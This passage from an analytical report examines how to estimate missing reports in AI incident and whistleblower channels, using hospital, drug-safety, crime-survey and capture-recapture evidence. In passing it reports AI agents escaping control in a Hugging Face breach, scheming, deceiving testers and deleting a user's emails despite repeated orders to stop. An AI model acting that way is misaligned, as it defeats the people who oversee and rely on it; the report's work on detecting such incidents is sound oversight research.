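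Most reports are workplace complaints because everyone has a manager and colleagues, and a person who is bullied knows it at once. Few people can see a model evade its controls, and those who do may not be harmed themselves. A channel's official purpose has little effect on what people report. US law requires listed companies to have reporting channels for accounting concerns, yet Stubben and Welch found that only 0.7% of reports were about accounting, while 54.9% were about human resources. An AI company that sets up a channel for safety concerns should expect most reports to be about other things, unless it limits what the channel accepts.

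The 0.69% share may well be too low for an AI company, where product safety problems are more central to the work. Ten times that share would give three or four reports a year. The company would need to publish its safety reports separately for the figure to be useful.

The subjects of reports also vary with their volume. NAVEX found that in organisations with the fewest reports per head, a much larger share of reports were about accounting and a much smaller share were about workplace conduct. This fits the conjecture that people who expect reporting to achieve little stop reporting minor matters first. But some of these organisations may advertise their hotline only for financial concerns, which would produce the same mix even if nobody were discouraged from reporting.

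Changes over time are ambiguous too. NAVEX's median fell from about 1.40 before the pandemic to 1.26 in 2021, and NAVEX attributes such falls to people's fear of drawing attention to themselves in uncertain times. But people who work from home have fewer chances to harass each other in person or to witness theft, so some of the decline could have happened because employees had less to report.

### How far these findings apply to AI companies

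The evidence on ordinary internal lines should apply fairly well to AI companies, whose staff also have managers, grievances and expense accounts. If a general ethics line at a company with thousands of employees receives almost no reports, staff with complaints probably aren't using it, since every large company has workplace disputes. Many AI companies are also young and growing fast, like the firms that used their systems less in Stubben and Welch's data, so we should expect lower volumes from them even if nothing about AI discourages reporting. Those low volumes still wouldn't be a sign of health, because fast growth may be what leaves a company without a working channel.

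The link with lawsuits is harder to apply. Complaints about harassment or fraud can warn a company of the kind of trouble that ends in court, but a company with many such complaints isn't necessarily less likely to lose control of a model. Comparing the leading developers can't test this soon. With six companies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and AI catastrophes, like plane crashes, are too rare to correlate with report volumes.

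Vendor incident portals need a different denominator, because their reports come mostly from users. A product with 500 million users will get more reports than one with 5 million, even if the larger product is safer. Reports per million users would be a better measure, but that rate would still rise if the company made the reporting form easier to find.

In regulatory reporting regimes, the organisation decides whether to report, not an individual member of staff. A nurse who files an incident report usually isn't the person a regulator would fine, while an AI developer that reports a critical safety incident is reporting on itself. The argument that many reports show trust between staff and managers therefore doesn't apply to these regimes, and a developer with a high count could be unusually honest or unusually careless.

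In other industries, a reporting regime limited to severe events would produce counts that follow harm, because severe events are hard to miss. A death on a building site, for example, leaves a body, a hospital record and an insurance claim. But after the first sign of the Hugging Face breach, which was among the most serious AI incidents of 2026, OpenAI took 69 days to recognise that its own agents were responsible. If severe AI incidents can stay hidden that long, their counts may behave more like those of minor injuries, where the organisations that look hardest report the most.

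## Estimating how many reports are missing

A count of reports is much more useful with an estimate of the share of events it includes. Researchers in medicine, criminology and data protection have methods for estimating that share, and these could work for AI channels if the right records exist.

### Comparing a channel with a fuller record

The most direct method is to check the channel against a second source. A good example is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the US health department's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG).

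HHS OIG reviewed the records of a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened them for signs of harm. Physicians then read the 420 flagged cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The office asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event. The hospitals answered for 293 of the events and had reports of 40, or 14%. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system.

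Severity made little difference. Staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The type of event mattered more. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall is sudden and obvious, while an infection develops over days and staff may come to see it as routine.

HHS OIG asked hospital administrators, rather than staff, why reports were missing. For 62% of all events, administrators thought staff had not seen the event as reportable, for instance because there was no visible error or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them. Administrators did not mention fear of punishment, but they would be unlikely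 to volunteer it.

The true figure could be higher or lower than 14%. It would be higher if hospitals failed to hand over some reports, and they may have lost some or preferred to withhold them, since the search took place about two years after the events. But reviewers could only find harm that had left traces in a patient's records. If they missed a fifth of all events and staff reported none of those, the true figure would be about 11%.

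HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, examined patients who had left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 harm events, and HHS OIG couldn't tell whether they had missed another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The large apparent improvement on 2012 doesn't show that staff had become much more willing to report, because the follow-up also counted events that hospitals had found through other surveillance, such as their own reviews of medical records.

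Reports can also go missing between a hospital and its regulator. Hospitals had captured 94 of the events, and federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those to an outside authority. They reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. An AI company could similarly keep good internal records of its incidents while the state's count stayed near zero.

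Studies of medicines have found even lower reporting rates. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed studies in which researchers had searched intensively for harmful drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The median was only a little lower, at 85%, in 19 studies that each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug.

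Some severe drug reactions are rarely reported to the authorities. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which large areas of skin detach. The national monitoring programme had received reports of 4% of the 674 episodes over six years. But the same review describes an Australian hospital that submitted reports for about 72% of its patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Outside medicine, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems.

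This range makes it risky to borrow a reporting probability from another field. Ten reports would imply about 11 events at the aviation rate and 250 at the Canadian one. Anyone who wants to know an AI channel's reporting rate will have to measure it in that channel.

### Capture–recapture

Often no record is complete enough to serve as the standard. Capture–recapture estimates the total from how much two incomplete records overlap. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the idea with wildlife. Biologists catch, tag and release some animals, then catch a second group. The larger the share of tagged animals in the second group, the smaller the population probably is.

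Suppose a company's channel holds 12 incidents from a year, an outside database holds 30 from the same company and year, and 4 incidents appear in both. The channel therefore holds 4 of the database's 30 cases, or 13%. If it holds 13% of all other incidents too, its 12 incidents must be 13% of the total, and the total is 90. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

total = channel's incidents × database's incidents ÷ incidents in both = 12 × 30 ÷ 4 = 90

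With small numbers this formula tends to give totals that are too high. Chapman's version corrects for that:

total = (12 + 1) × (30 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) − 1 = 79.6, or about 80

The two records together contain 38 different incidents (12 + 30 − 4), so the estimates imply that another 42 to 52 are in neither. The uncertainty is large because only four incidents appear in both records. A rough 95% interval around Chapman's estimate runs from the 38 known incidents to about 126 in total.

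Both formulas assume that an incident in the database is no more or less likely than any other to be in the channel. Often that is false. An employee who reports an incident internally might also tell a journalist, which would put the same incident in both records. Or staff might go to the press only after giving up on the channel, and then the records would overlap less than they should. In either case the estimate would change a great deal, even with the same 12 and 30 incidents:

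| Incidents in both records | Possible reason | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman | Share of database cases in the channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | People who use the channel also talk to the press | 45 | 44 | 27% |
| 4 | The records are independent | 90 | 80 | 13% |
| 2 | People go to the press instead of the channel | 180 | 133 | 7% |
| 0 | Bad luck, or the records cover different kinds of incident | No answer | 402 | 0% |

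If a channel holds 12 incidents, a database holds 30, and none appears in both, the Lincoln–Petersen formula divides by zero. Chapman's formula gives 402, but that is not a credible estimate. The rule of three is safer, and implies that the channel probably holds less than about 10% of the kind of cases in the database, so its 12 incidents suggest a total of at least 120. This bound also fails if the channel and the database would never record the same kind of incident.

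Estimates can also be wrong when nobody passes information from one record to the other, because some incidents are more noticeable than others. Imagine 100 incidents, of which 20 are dramatic and 80 are dull. Each record independently catches 60% of the dramatic ones and 5% of the dull ones, so each holds 16 incidents on average. About 7.4 incidents would be in both records on average, nearly all of them dramatic. The Lincoln–Petersen formula would then give a total of about 35 incidents instead of 100.

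Statisticians can add a third record and model the links between all three, but this only helps if the records are separate. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, planned to compare its records with two worldwide accident archives to estimate how many accidents it had missed. It dropped the plan because it had already imported both archives, so any overlap would only have shown that the import had worked.

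Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents while deliberately killing and restarting the software that forwarded log records. A separate ledger gave the true number of actions. The estimate combined the surviving logs with a record of what had changed in the system by the end. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their data. Counting all of those as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300 (89.7%), which is too close to the 90% target set in advance to show whether the method met it.

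Without the record of final changes, the interval contained the true value in only 10 of the 277 runs. In simulations, it contained the true value 56% of the time when the logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, and 19% of the time when the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final record. In both cases, nothing in the output indicated that the estimate was wrong. Theodoro therefore recommends checking how the logs work before trusting the result.

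Analysts also have to decide which records describe the same incident. In another of these simulations, matching actions by what they did instead of by an exact identifier lowered the success rate from about 95% to 40% in one of two settings. Incident reports rarely share an identifier, so analysts could easily count a whistleblower's account of "a model reaching the internet in May" and a news story about the same event as two incidents. This would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate.

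### Asking people who could have reported

Criminologists have long known that police figures leave out many crimes, so they also survey the public. The US National Crime Victimization Survey interviews people in a large random sample of households every six months. Interviewers ask people about specific experiences, such as being attacked or threatened, because many victims don't think of what happened to them as a crime. For each incident, they ask whether the police found out and, if not, why. According to victims, the police typically learn of fewer than half of violent crimes.

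Researchers could survey AI staff in the same way, asking whether they had seen specific events, such as an agent using an account without permission, rather than "critical safety incidents". They would also ask whether anyone had reported each event, and through which channel. Several colleagues might describe the same event, so the survey would need to collect enough detail to remove duplicates. That could be difficult if confidentiality agreements prevent staff from describing events to outsiders.

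In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 38% of 132 health professionals surveyed said they had not always reported the suspected drug reactions they knew of. This is a share of people, not of reactions, so a doctor who failed to report once counts the same as one who failed to report fifty times. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with Hazell and Shakir's 94%.

The answers also depended on what people had noticed. Among those who had reported at least one reaction, 51% said they had always reported. Among those who had never reported any, 78% said the same, because they said they had never come across a suspected reaction. Some of them had probably seen reactions without recognising them. A survey can estimate how often people report what they notice, but it leaves out the problems nobody noticed, which may be the majority with AI agents.

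Sample size is a bigger problem in AI than in crime research. Suppose 50 employees answer a survey, 10 of them have each seen a different reportable event, and 3 of those events led to a report. The estimated reporting probability is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%. A company with a few hundred safety staff may not have enough people to narrow that interval much, even if they all take part.

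Letting employees choose whether to answer the survey can distort the estimate further. Suppose 100 employees have seen events and half of them reported, so the true reporting rate is 50%. If 40% of those who stayed silent answer the survey but only 10% of those who reported do, the respondents are 20 silent employees and 5 who reported, and the estimate is 20%. If the response rates are swapped, the estimate is 80%. Crime surveys limit this problem by choosing households at random and going back to those that don't respond. An AI company could also pick employees at random, and have an outside body guarantee their anonymity.

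### Jumps after a change in law or publicity

A jump in reports after a rule change puts an upper limit on the probability that an incident was reported before the change. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, required organisations to tell regulators about most breaches of personal data within 72 hours. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said it received about 3,300 breach reports in the year from April 2017 and about 14,000 between 25 May 2018 and 1 May 2019.

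If the number of breaches was the same in both periods, organisations had previously reported at most about 24% of them. But that limit only holds if the extra reports were about the same kind of breach as the earlier ones. Some organisations probably reported trivial mistakes to be safe, and others may have started looking harder for breaches. If half of the 14,000 reports concerned breaches nobody would have counted before, the comparable figure is 7,000, and the limit rises to 47%.

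A gradual rise in reports is harder to interpret than a sudden one. Reports of harmful drug reactions in Ghana rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). If the true rate of reactions was constant, health workers reported no more than about 10% of them in 2012. But over six years people may have started taking more medicines, which would cause more reactions.

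Publicity can have a similar effect to a law. The disclosures by other AI companies that followed OpenAI's in July 2026 suggest that earlier disclosures had been far from complete. They can't be used to reliably estimate the percentage missing, because there were few cases and AI agents were also becoming more capable and more widely used.

### Public databases of AI incidents

All these methods except the last need a second source, and the obvious candidates for AI are public databases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review submissions before publishing them, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). AIAAIC, a similar collection, also accepts controversies about AI, so we shouldn't expect the two to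 contain the same cases.

Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors made 4,932 (84%) of the 5,866 submissions the AI Incident Database had received. Most of these contributors submit an incident after reading an article about it, though some also search for cases with keyword alerts. If several of them became busy or lost interest, the number of recorded incidents could drop without any change in AI safety.

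The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated system, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It gathers news stories from around the world and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could have led to harm) and unrelated stories. It therefore relies less on volunteers but even more on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC also draw mainly on news and trade media.

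Capture–recapture would therefore work poorly between these databases, because they all tend to include incidents that a major newspaper covers and miss those that no newspaper covers. The overlap would be too large, making the estimated total too low.

The three databases are closely linked, as the largest attempt to combine them shows. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged them into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. It first joined records that cited the same news article or the same AI Incident Database number. Language models then judged which of the remaining records described the same event. The models were instructed to keep records apart in unclear cases, so some duplicates probably remain.

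Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI causes. They found 1,901 incidents involving a company that had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%) in their filings.

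The study shows that investors' documents are nearly useless as a second source for individual AI incidents. Treating its 1.7% figure as a reporting probability would be a mistake, because companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one misleading answer from a chatbot is not important to an investor in Alphabet. The study also leaves out companies that don't file with the commission, including OpenAI, which has more incidents in the databases than any filing company except Alphabet.

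Delay also affects comparisons between a channel and these databases. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew when the harm began, the date in the database was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of them it was more than 485 days later. A comparison of 2026 incidents made in early 2027 would therefore miss many that the databases will eventually contain.

### Incidents that users post online

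Many problems with AI agents never make the news because they affect one user and cause little damage. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for such cases. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share, and for related behaviour, such as ignoring instructions.

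The team collected about 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with a problem or a reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. After removing duplicates, the team had 698 incidents. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop.

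The AI Incident Database had recorded only a small fraction of these 698 incidents. This is good evidence that databases built on news coverage miss most minor misbehaviour by agents, but not that they miss most serious harm, because 516 of the incidents had the minimum score of 5. That score means the evidence was incomplete, the behaviour was minor or the post was not fully credible. Some incidents may also have been ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files because it misunderstood its instructions.

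The collection also has large gaps. It covers only one social network, whose users are unusually interested in technology. Confidentiality rules often prevent professional developers from posting what they see, and less experienced users may not recognise strange behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate in their data, but say nobody can determine how much higher without AI developers' internal monitoring data.

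Changes over time are as hard to interpret here as in other channels. The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, almost five times as many, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only by a factor of 1.7. If people had just started posting more about the subject, both numbers should have risen by a similar proportion. More capable agents and wider use could explain the difference, but users may also have become better at documenting what they saw.

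A vendor could use this collection as a second source alongside its incident portal, checking how many of the incidents involving its own products were also reported through the portal. People who post in public are probably more likely than others to tell the company too, which would make the portal's coverage look more complete than it is. But the bias could also run the other way, since many people post on X because they don't know where else to go.

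### Records inside a laboratory

The public sources contain little information about what happens inside AI companies. The press learns of an incident when it affects somebody outside the company or when somebody inside talks. If an agent deceives its testers and they quietly fix the problem, there is no victim to complain, and the only witnesses are employees with confidentiality agreements. The Hugging Face breach became public because it had an outside victim.

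Capture–recapture can estimate how many incidents two records missed by chance, but not how many they had no chance of recording. A larger database or a better formula wouldn't solve this. If 4 of the 30 incidents in a news-based database were also reported to a company's internal line, the line captured about 13% of the incidents that became public. It may have captured a much larger or smaller share of those that stayed inside the company.

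Estimating the number of missing reports requires the company's own records. The most complete are the logs of what AI agents did and the alerts from the systems that monitor them. A company could copy the method hospitals use by drawing a random sample of agent runs, having experienced reviewers read them for reportable events, and comparing the events they find with the reports the channel received.

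Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs in a year. Reviewers read 2,000 of them and find 20 reportable events, which suggests about 1,000 in the whole year. If the channel received 30 reports of such events, the reporting probability is about 3%. The 95% interval is roughly 2% to 5%, which is narrow enough to be useful. These figures assume that the events occur independently and that each of the 30 reports is about a different event of the kind the reviewers were looking for.

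Very rare events are harder to estimate because even 2,000 runs might contain none. Reviewers could screen all the runs with an automated monitor and read only those it flags, as the physicians did with patients' records. The estimate would leave out any events the monitor missed.

Comparing the channel with security tickets, the records that staff open when they investigate a possible problem, would measure only how often people report events that someone has already noticed. If the channel has reports of 40% of the serious events in the tickets but only 3% of those in the logs, most of the missing reports are missing because nobody noticed the events. Better monitoring would then help more than stronger protection for whistleblowers.

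Companies would have to check whether these records are independent. If an alert automatically opens a ticket, and the ticket automatically creates an incident report, all three will agree closely even if the monitor misses most events. In Theodoro's experiment, the estimate depended on a record of final changes that didn't come from the logging software. A company's equivalent might be access records from outside services its agents used, or an audit by people who hadn't seen the alerts.

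Logs also can't reveal every kind of wrongdoing. They may show that an agent left its test environment, but not that a manager ignored a warning about it or told an engineer to leave a finding out of a report. A confidential survey of randomly chosen staff is probably the best available second source for those events.

### Whether anyone has measured an AI channel

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the reporting probability for any AI incident or whistleblower channel, or used capture–recapture to estimate how many incidents the AI incident databases miss. The closest published figures measure other things, such as how often companies mention incidents to investors or how many actions are missing from an agent's logs.

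The largest obstacle is access to data. Outsiders' databases contain few of the relevant incidents, and outsiders have no report counts from the channels to compare them with. Companies have both the counts and the logs. But a company that made the estimate might well get a result like the hospitals' 14%, and publishing it would make the company look worse than a competitor that had never checked.

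## Checks that tell a quiet channel from a broken one

A board, auditor or regulator can often decide whether a channel works without knowing how many reports are missing. The first step is to estimate how many reports a working channel should have received, because this shows whether the actual count is worth interpreting.

1. Define what the channel accepts, who can use it and what period the count covers.
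2. Estimate how many reports a working channel would have received, by multiplying the event rate, the exposure and the reporting probability. Make a low estimate and a high one, and write both down before looking at the count. Someone who already knows that the count is zero can easily think of reasons to expect zero.
3. If the low estimate is below about three, stop reading the count and test the channel directly. A working channel that should receive three reports on average would still receive none 5% of the time.
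4. If the low estimate is three or more and the count is far below it, assume that the channel is broken and use the checks below to find out where.
5. Start with the cheap checks. Test reports take minutes, and the channel's own records contain its response times. A staff survey takes weeks, and a search of a company's logs can take months.
6. Repair the earliest step that fails, then test again. A survey about trust is hard to interpret while the reporting form is broken.

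A count close to the estimate doesn't prove that the channel works. A general ethics line needs a separate estimate for its safety reports.

### Nine checks

Several of the checks come from existing guidance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects companies that run reactors to let staff raise safety concerns without fear. Its *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests measures such as the share of concerns that are anonymous, the backlog of unresolved concerns, and the number that staff take to the regulator instead of the company. *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025), a framework from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, lists 74 indicators. A company could collect many of them from its case files and a staff survey.

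| What to measure | Working channel | Broken channel | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness: share of randomly chosen staff who can find the channel and say what it covers | Most, in every team | Few, or mainly managers | Guidance |
| Results of test reports sent by every route | A person answers each one | Some disappear | Study (Soltes) |
| Time to the first answer from a person | Days | Weeks, or only an automatic receipt | Study (Soltes) for typical times |
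| Ratio of minor to severe reports | Many minor reports for each severe one | No minor reports, or no severe ones although other records show some | Hospital studies; the normal ratio for AI is unknown |
| Spread of reports across teams | Teams with similar work report at similar rates | Silence from teams with known incidents | Proposal, based on studies of city complaints |
| Share of serious cases that surfaced first in the press, in court or with a regulator | Small | Large | Guidance, and research on external whistleblowers |
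| Overlap with a second source | The channel holds a large share of the source's cases | It holds few | Studies of hospitals and medicines |
| Reporters' careers a year later | Pay, promotions and departures match those of similar colleagues | Reporters do worse | Proposal, based on surveys of retaliation |
| Report volume after a publicised incident | Rises for a while | Doesn't move | Proposal |

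Deciding what counts as "most" or "few" is a judgement call. In its guidance, the NRC recommends watching trends in several indicators. It warns that "no single indicator is sufficient in itself" to find weaknesses and that no absolute measurement shows that a workplace is unhealthy.

### How much evidence each check needs

One test report by each route is enough to find a dead address or a disconnected phone line. Finding occasional failures takes more tests. If a company sends 10 test reports and gets 10 answers, the channel could still be losing up to 26% of reports (the upper 95% bound). Sending 30 tests a year is a small burden, and if all 30 are answered, the bound falls to about 10%.

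An awareness survey should ask staff what they would do as well as what they know. Nowers and Terracol suggest asking whether they would report wrongdoing internally and whether they would rather report it outside. The NRC guidance also recommends interviewing people who leave, since they may describe concerns they weren't comfortable raising before. People leaving an AI company may disclose little in these interviews if they still depend on the company for the value of their shares.

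One check is the ratio of minor to severe reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If we expect 1% of the reports to an AI channel to be severe, there is a 37% chance that 100 reports would include no severe ones, so their absence is no cause for alarm. With 500 reports, the chance drops to 0.7%, so if none are severe, someone should investigate what is happening to the severe cases.

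A team can also file no reports by chance. If six equally large teams with the same work file 12 reports between them, there is a 56% chance that at least one team files none. With 40 reports, the chance is 0.4%. A company with only a few reports should therefore look into a silent team only where another record, such as a security ticket, shows that the team had an incident.

The share of cases that surface outside the company is more useful than the number. Suppose staff at each of two companies take 10 concerns to a regulator in a year. If one company received 200 concerns internally and the other received 5, the second has much more reason to worry. For serious cases, the NRC guidance suggests comparing how many problems staff found with how many came to light through a failure or an outside inspection. This check works poorly for incidents that never leave a laboratory, because outsiders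 cannot find out about them.

Checking for retaliation by following reporters' careers takes time, because a few departures can happen by chance. Suppose 10 people report, and 15% of similar staff leave in a normal year. Even if nobody retaliates, there is an 18% chance that three or more will leave, but only a 1% chance that five or more will. People who report may also have already been in conflict with a manager, so the comparison should be with colleagues in the same team and role. The company can't follow anonymous reporters' careers, but it can ask about their experience through the channel. Nowers and Terracol recommend asking people who complained of retaliation for feedback when the case closes, and again after six months or a year if possible.

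A publicised incident should raise the number of reports because it teaches people to recognise similar events. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, for example, staff elsewhere had a clear example of an escaped agent. If an internal line at a company running thousands of agents received no reports over the next two months, its directors should have asked why. The lack of reports would still be fairly weak evidence of a broken channel, since staff may have taken their findings straight to the security team.

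### Three low counts with different verdicts

The following cases are invented, and each count covers one year.

| | Internal whistleblower line | State reporting regime | Vendor incident portal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report | 2,000 staff | 10 developers | 5 million users |
| Basis for the estimate | 0.22 to 1.06 reports per 100 staff | One reportable event per 50 developer-years, 90% of them reported | One reportable fault per 10,000 users, 5% of them reported |
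| Reports expected from a working channel | 4 to 21 | 0.18 | 25 |
| Reports received | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| What the count suggests | Probably broken | Nothing | Broken, if the assumed fault rate is roughly right |

#### No reports from 2,000 staff

The company's line accepts any ethics complaint. The lower benchmark is the median for all companies in the Australian survey, and the higher one is the NAVEX median for organisations that count only web forms and hotline calls. Even at the lower rate, chance alone would produce a year with no reports only about 1% of the time. Companies vary more than that formula allows, and many in the Australian survey received no reports. But some of those may have had broken channels too, so their lack of reports doesn't show that this company's channel works.

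The auditor sends test reports by web, phone and email, and a person answers each within two days. A survey of 200 randomly chosen staff then finds that only 60 know how to reach the line. Forty respondents have seen something in the past year that the line covers, of whom 22 told a manager and 18 told nobody. This suggests that about 400 people across the company had something to report and that none of them used the line.

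The company can conclude that the line receives reports properly but staff don't use it. It should publicise the line and find out why 18 people stayed silent. If nearly all 40 had told a manager who dealt with the problem, the low use of the line would be much less worrying, because concerns would be reaching the company by another route.

The conclusion would also change if the line accepted only product safety reports. Even if their share of all reports were ten times what it is in NAVEX's data, the higher estimate would fall from 21 to 1.5 reports a year, and zero reports from the same 2,000 people would be uninformative.

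#### No reports from ten developers

This state requires developers to report only catastrophes and near-catastrophes. Its channel has the same expected count as the working catastrophe channel described earlier, which receives no reports in most years, so the regulator stops interpreting the count.

The regulator first sends a labelled test report through the state's portal, and the duty officer answers within an hour. The regulator then gives each developer five short incident descriptions, three of which meet the legal definition, and asks which ones the developer would report and who would decide. Eight developers pick the right three, and two can't say who would decide. No incident reported in the press that year met the definition.

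The portal works, eight developers seem ready to report, and two need to fix their procedures. Nobody can tell from this whether a developer would report a real incident that could lead to a fine, so the zero is still neither good news nor bad. The regulator should publish the estimate of 0.18 alongside the zero, so that readers don't mistake the zero for evidence of safety.

Requiring companies to report near misses would make the count more informative. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites an estimate from medicine that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If this state had even 50 near misses for each reportable catastrophe, there would be about 10 a year, and a year without reports would be suspicious. A voluntary scheme might attract too few companies to achieve this. When the US railway regulator set up a confidential scheme for close calls, only 23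 of about 800 railway companies took part. A company that hasn't joined adds nothing to a scheme's exposure, so the regulator should leave it out of the estimate.

#### Five reports from millions of users

The vendor's portal has received more reports than the other two channels combined, but it is the most clearly broken. If a working portal should receive 25 reports, the chance of it receiving five or fewer is about one in 700,000. The estimate of 25 assumes that users report 5% of the faults they meet, which is cautious. In a European Commission poll that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites, consumers reported product problems to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time. But the fault rate is a guess. If only one user in 50,000 met a reportable fault, the expected number of reports would be five.

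The vendor therefore needs a second source. Its staff search social media and find 40 posts about faults that the portal covers. Only one of these faults was also reported through the portal, so the portal receives about 2.5% of such faults, and probably no more than 13%. The vendor then asks ten volunteers to report a fault. Three find the portal, and the other seven press the feedback button under the chatbot's answer.

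The portal is broken because users can't find it. Many of the missing reports may already be in the feedback data, where nobody is looking for safety incidents. Sending those reports to the right team would probably help more than advertising the portal, although somebody would first have to separate them from complaints about dull or wrong answers.

### Targets and bonuses

Once a board starts watching report volume, managers have a reason to change it. Suppose a company sets a target of 20 safety reports a quarter and its staff normally find five problems worth reporting. Managers can meet the target by asking for 15 trivial reports, but then the people who read the reports have less time for the five that matter.

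The board can avoid this by setting targets for how the channel performs, such as the share of test reports answered within a week, rather than for volume. It should also look at reports by severity. This takes staff time, and directors lose a single, easy-to-follow number. Managers can game the new targets too, for example by sending quick but empty replies, so somebody has to read a sample of the answers.

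Bonuses for having no incidents discourage reporting, so a company may record fewer incidents while having just as many. Suppose each of 20 people in a team gets $2,000 if the team has no incidents that year. Anyone who reports one loses $2,000 and costs their colleagues another $38,000 in total. A bonus for launching a model on time can have the same effect if an open incident would delay the launch.

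The simplest remedy is to remove the condition from the bonus. A company that still wants to reward safety could pay people for fixing problems, or base the bonus on an outside audit that would find unreported incidents. Audits cost money, and a bonus for fixing problems could tempt people to exaggerate small ones. If the company drops the bonus entirely, it gives up whatever extra care the money encouraged.

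Punishing people for mistakes they report discourages reporting, as a zero-incident bonus does. The NRC guidance advises managers to treat prompt self-reporting and correction as mitigating circumstances, while still holding staff accountable for errors. The drawback is that some careless people receive lighter penalties. Public praise can also discourage reporting, because some employees don't want their colleagues to know that they reported. Managers can avoid this by asking before thanking anyone in public.

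The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage reports. In a survey cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court. A law could protect AI incident reports in the same way, but people harmed by an AI system might then lose evidence they need.

### Figures that identify a reporter

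A small published count can reveal who made a report. If a company says its ten-person evaluation team made one report last quarter, the team's manager may work out who wrote it. Nowers and Terracol recommend giving ranges such as "1–3" for small numbers, and exact figures only above a threshold of three or five.

Ranges don't hide a number if readers can recover it by subtraction. If a company publishes a total of 12 reports, with 5 from one department, 6 from another and "1–3" from a third, readers can work out that the third department made one. The company would have to hide another department's figure as well, or publish only the total.

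Publishing counts as ranges makes the record less informative. A reader can't tell whether a count in the range "1–3" has tripled, and most annual figures for safety reports at an AI company could fall in that range. As a compromise, a company can publish totals over several years and give the exact annual figures to an auditor in confidence, but the public then learns about changes late and has to trust the auditor. A zero doesn't identify a reporter, so companies can publish it exactly.

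### Companies that grade themselves

A company that runs its own checks can choose friendly teams for the survey, send test reports only to the route that works, or leave a bad result out of its annual report. Nuclear inspectors reduce this problem by choosing whom to speak to themselves. The NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021) sets out what they do when they suspect staff at a site are afraid to raise concerns.

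The inspectors select staff at random from the site's organisation charts and hold focus groups of 8 to 12 people from the same work group. Hearing from 10–20% of each group is usually enough. They speak to supervisors separately. They ask whether anyone knows of a colleague who got a bad response after raising a concern, and whether anything in the past 18 months could have discouraged people from doing so. They also look for heavy overtime, pressure from schedules or costs, and earlier concerns that managers ignored. People can answer these questions without revealing whether they have reported anything themselves, but a frightened person may still say little in front of colleagues, so the inspectors also interview some people individually.

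Such an inspection takes an estimated 40–80 hours. At the company with 2,000 staff, hearing from 10% of them would take 17 to 25 focus groups. Each lasts about an hour and needs two inspectors, so the groups alone would take 34–50 inspector-hours and 200 hours of staff time. That is little time for a leading AI company. Confidentiality is probably the bigger problem, since outsiders would hear about unreleased models and unfixed security flaws, and the company would need to agree with them in advance on what they may publish.

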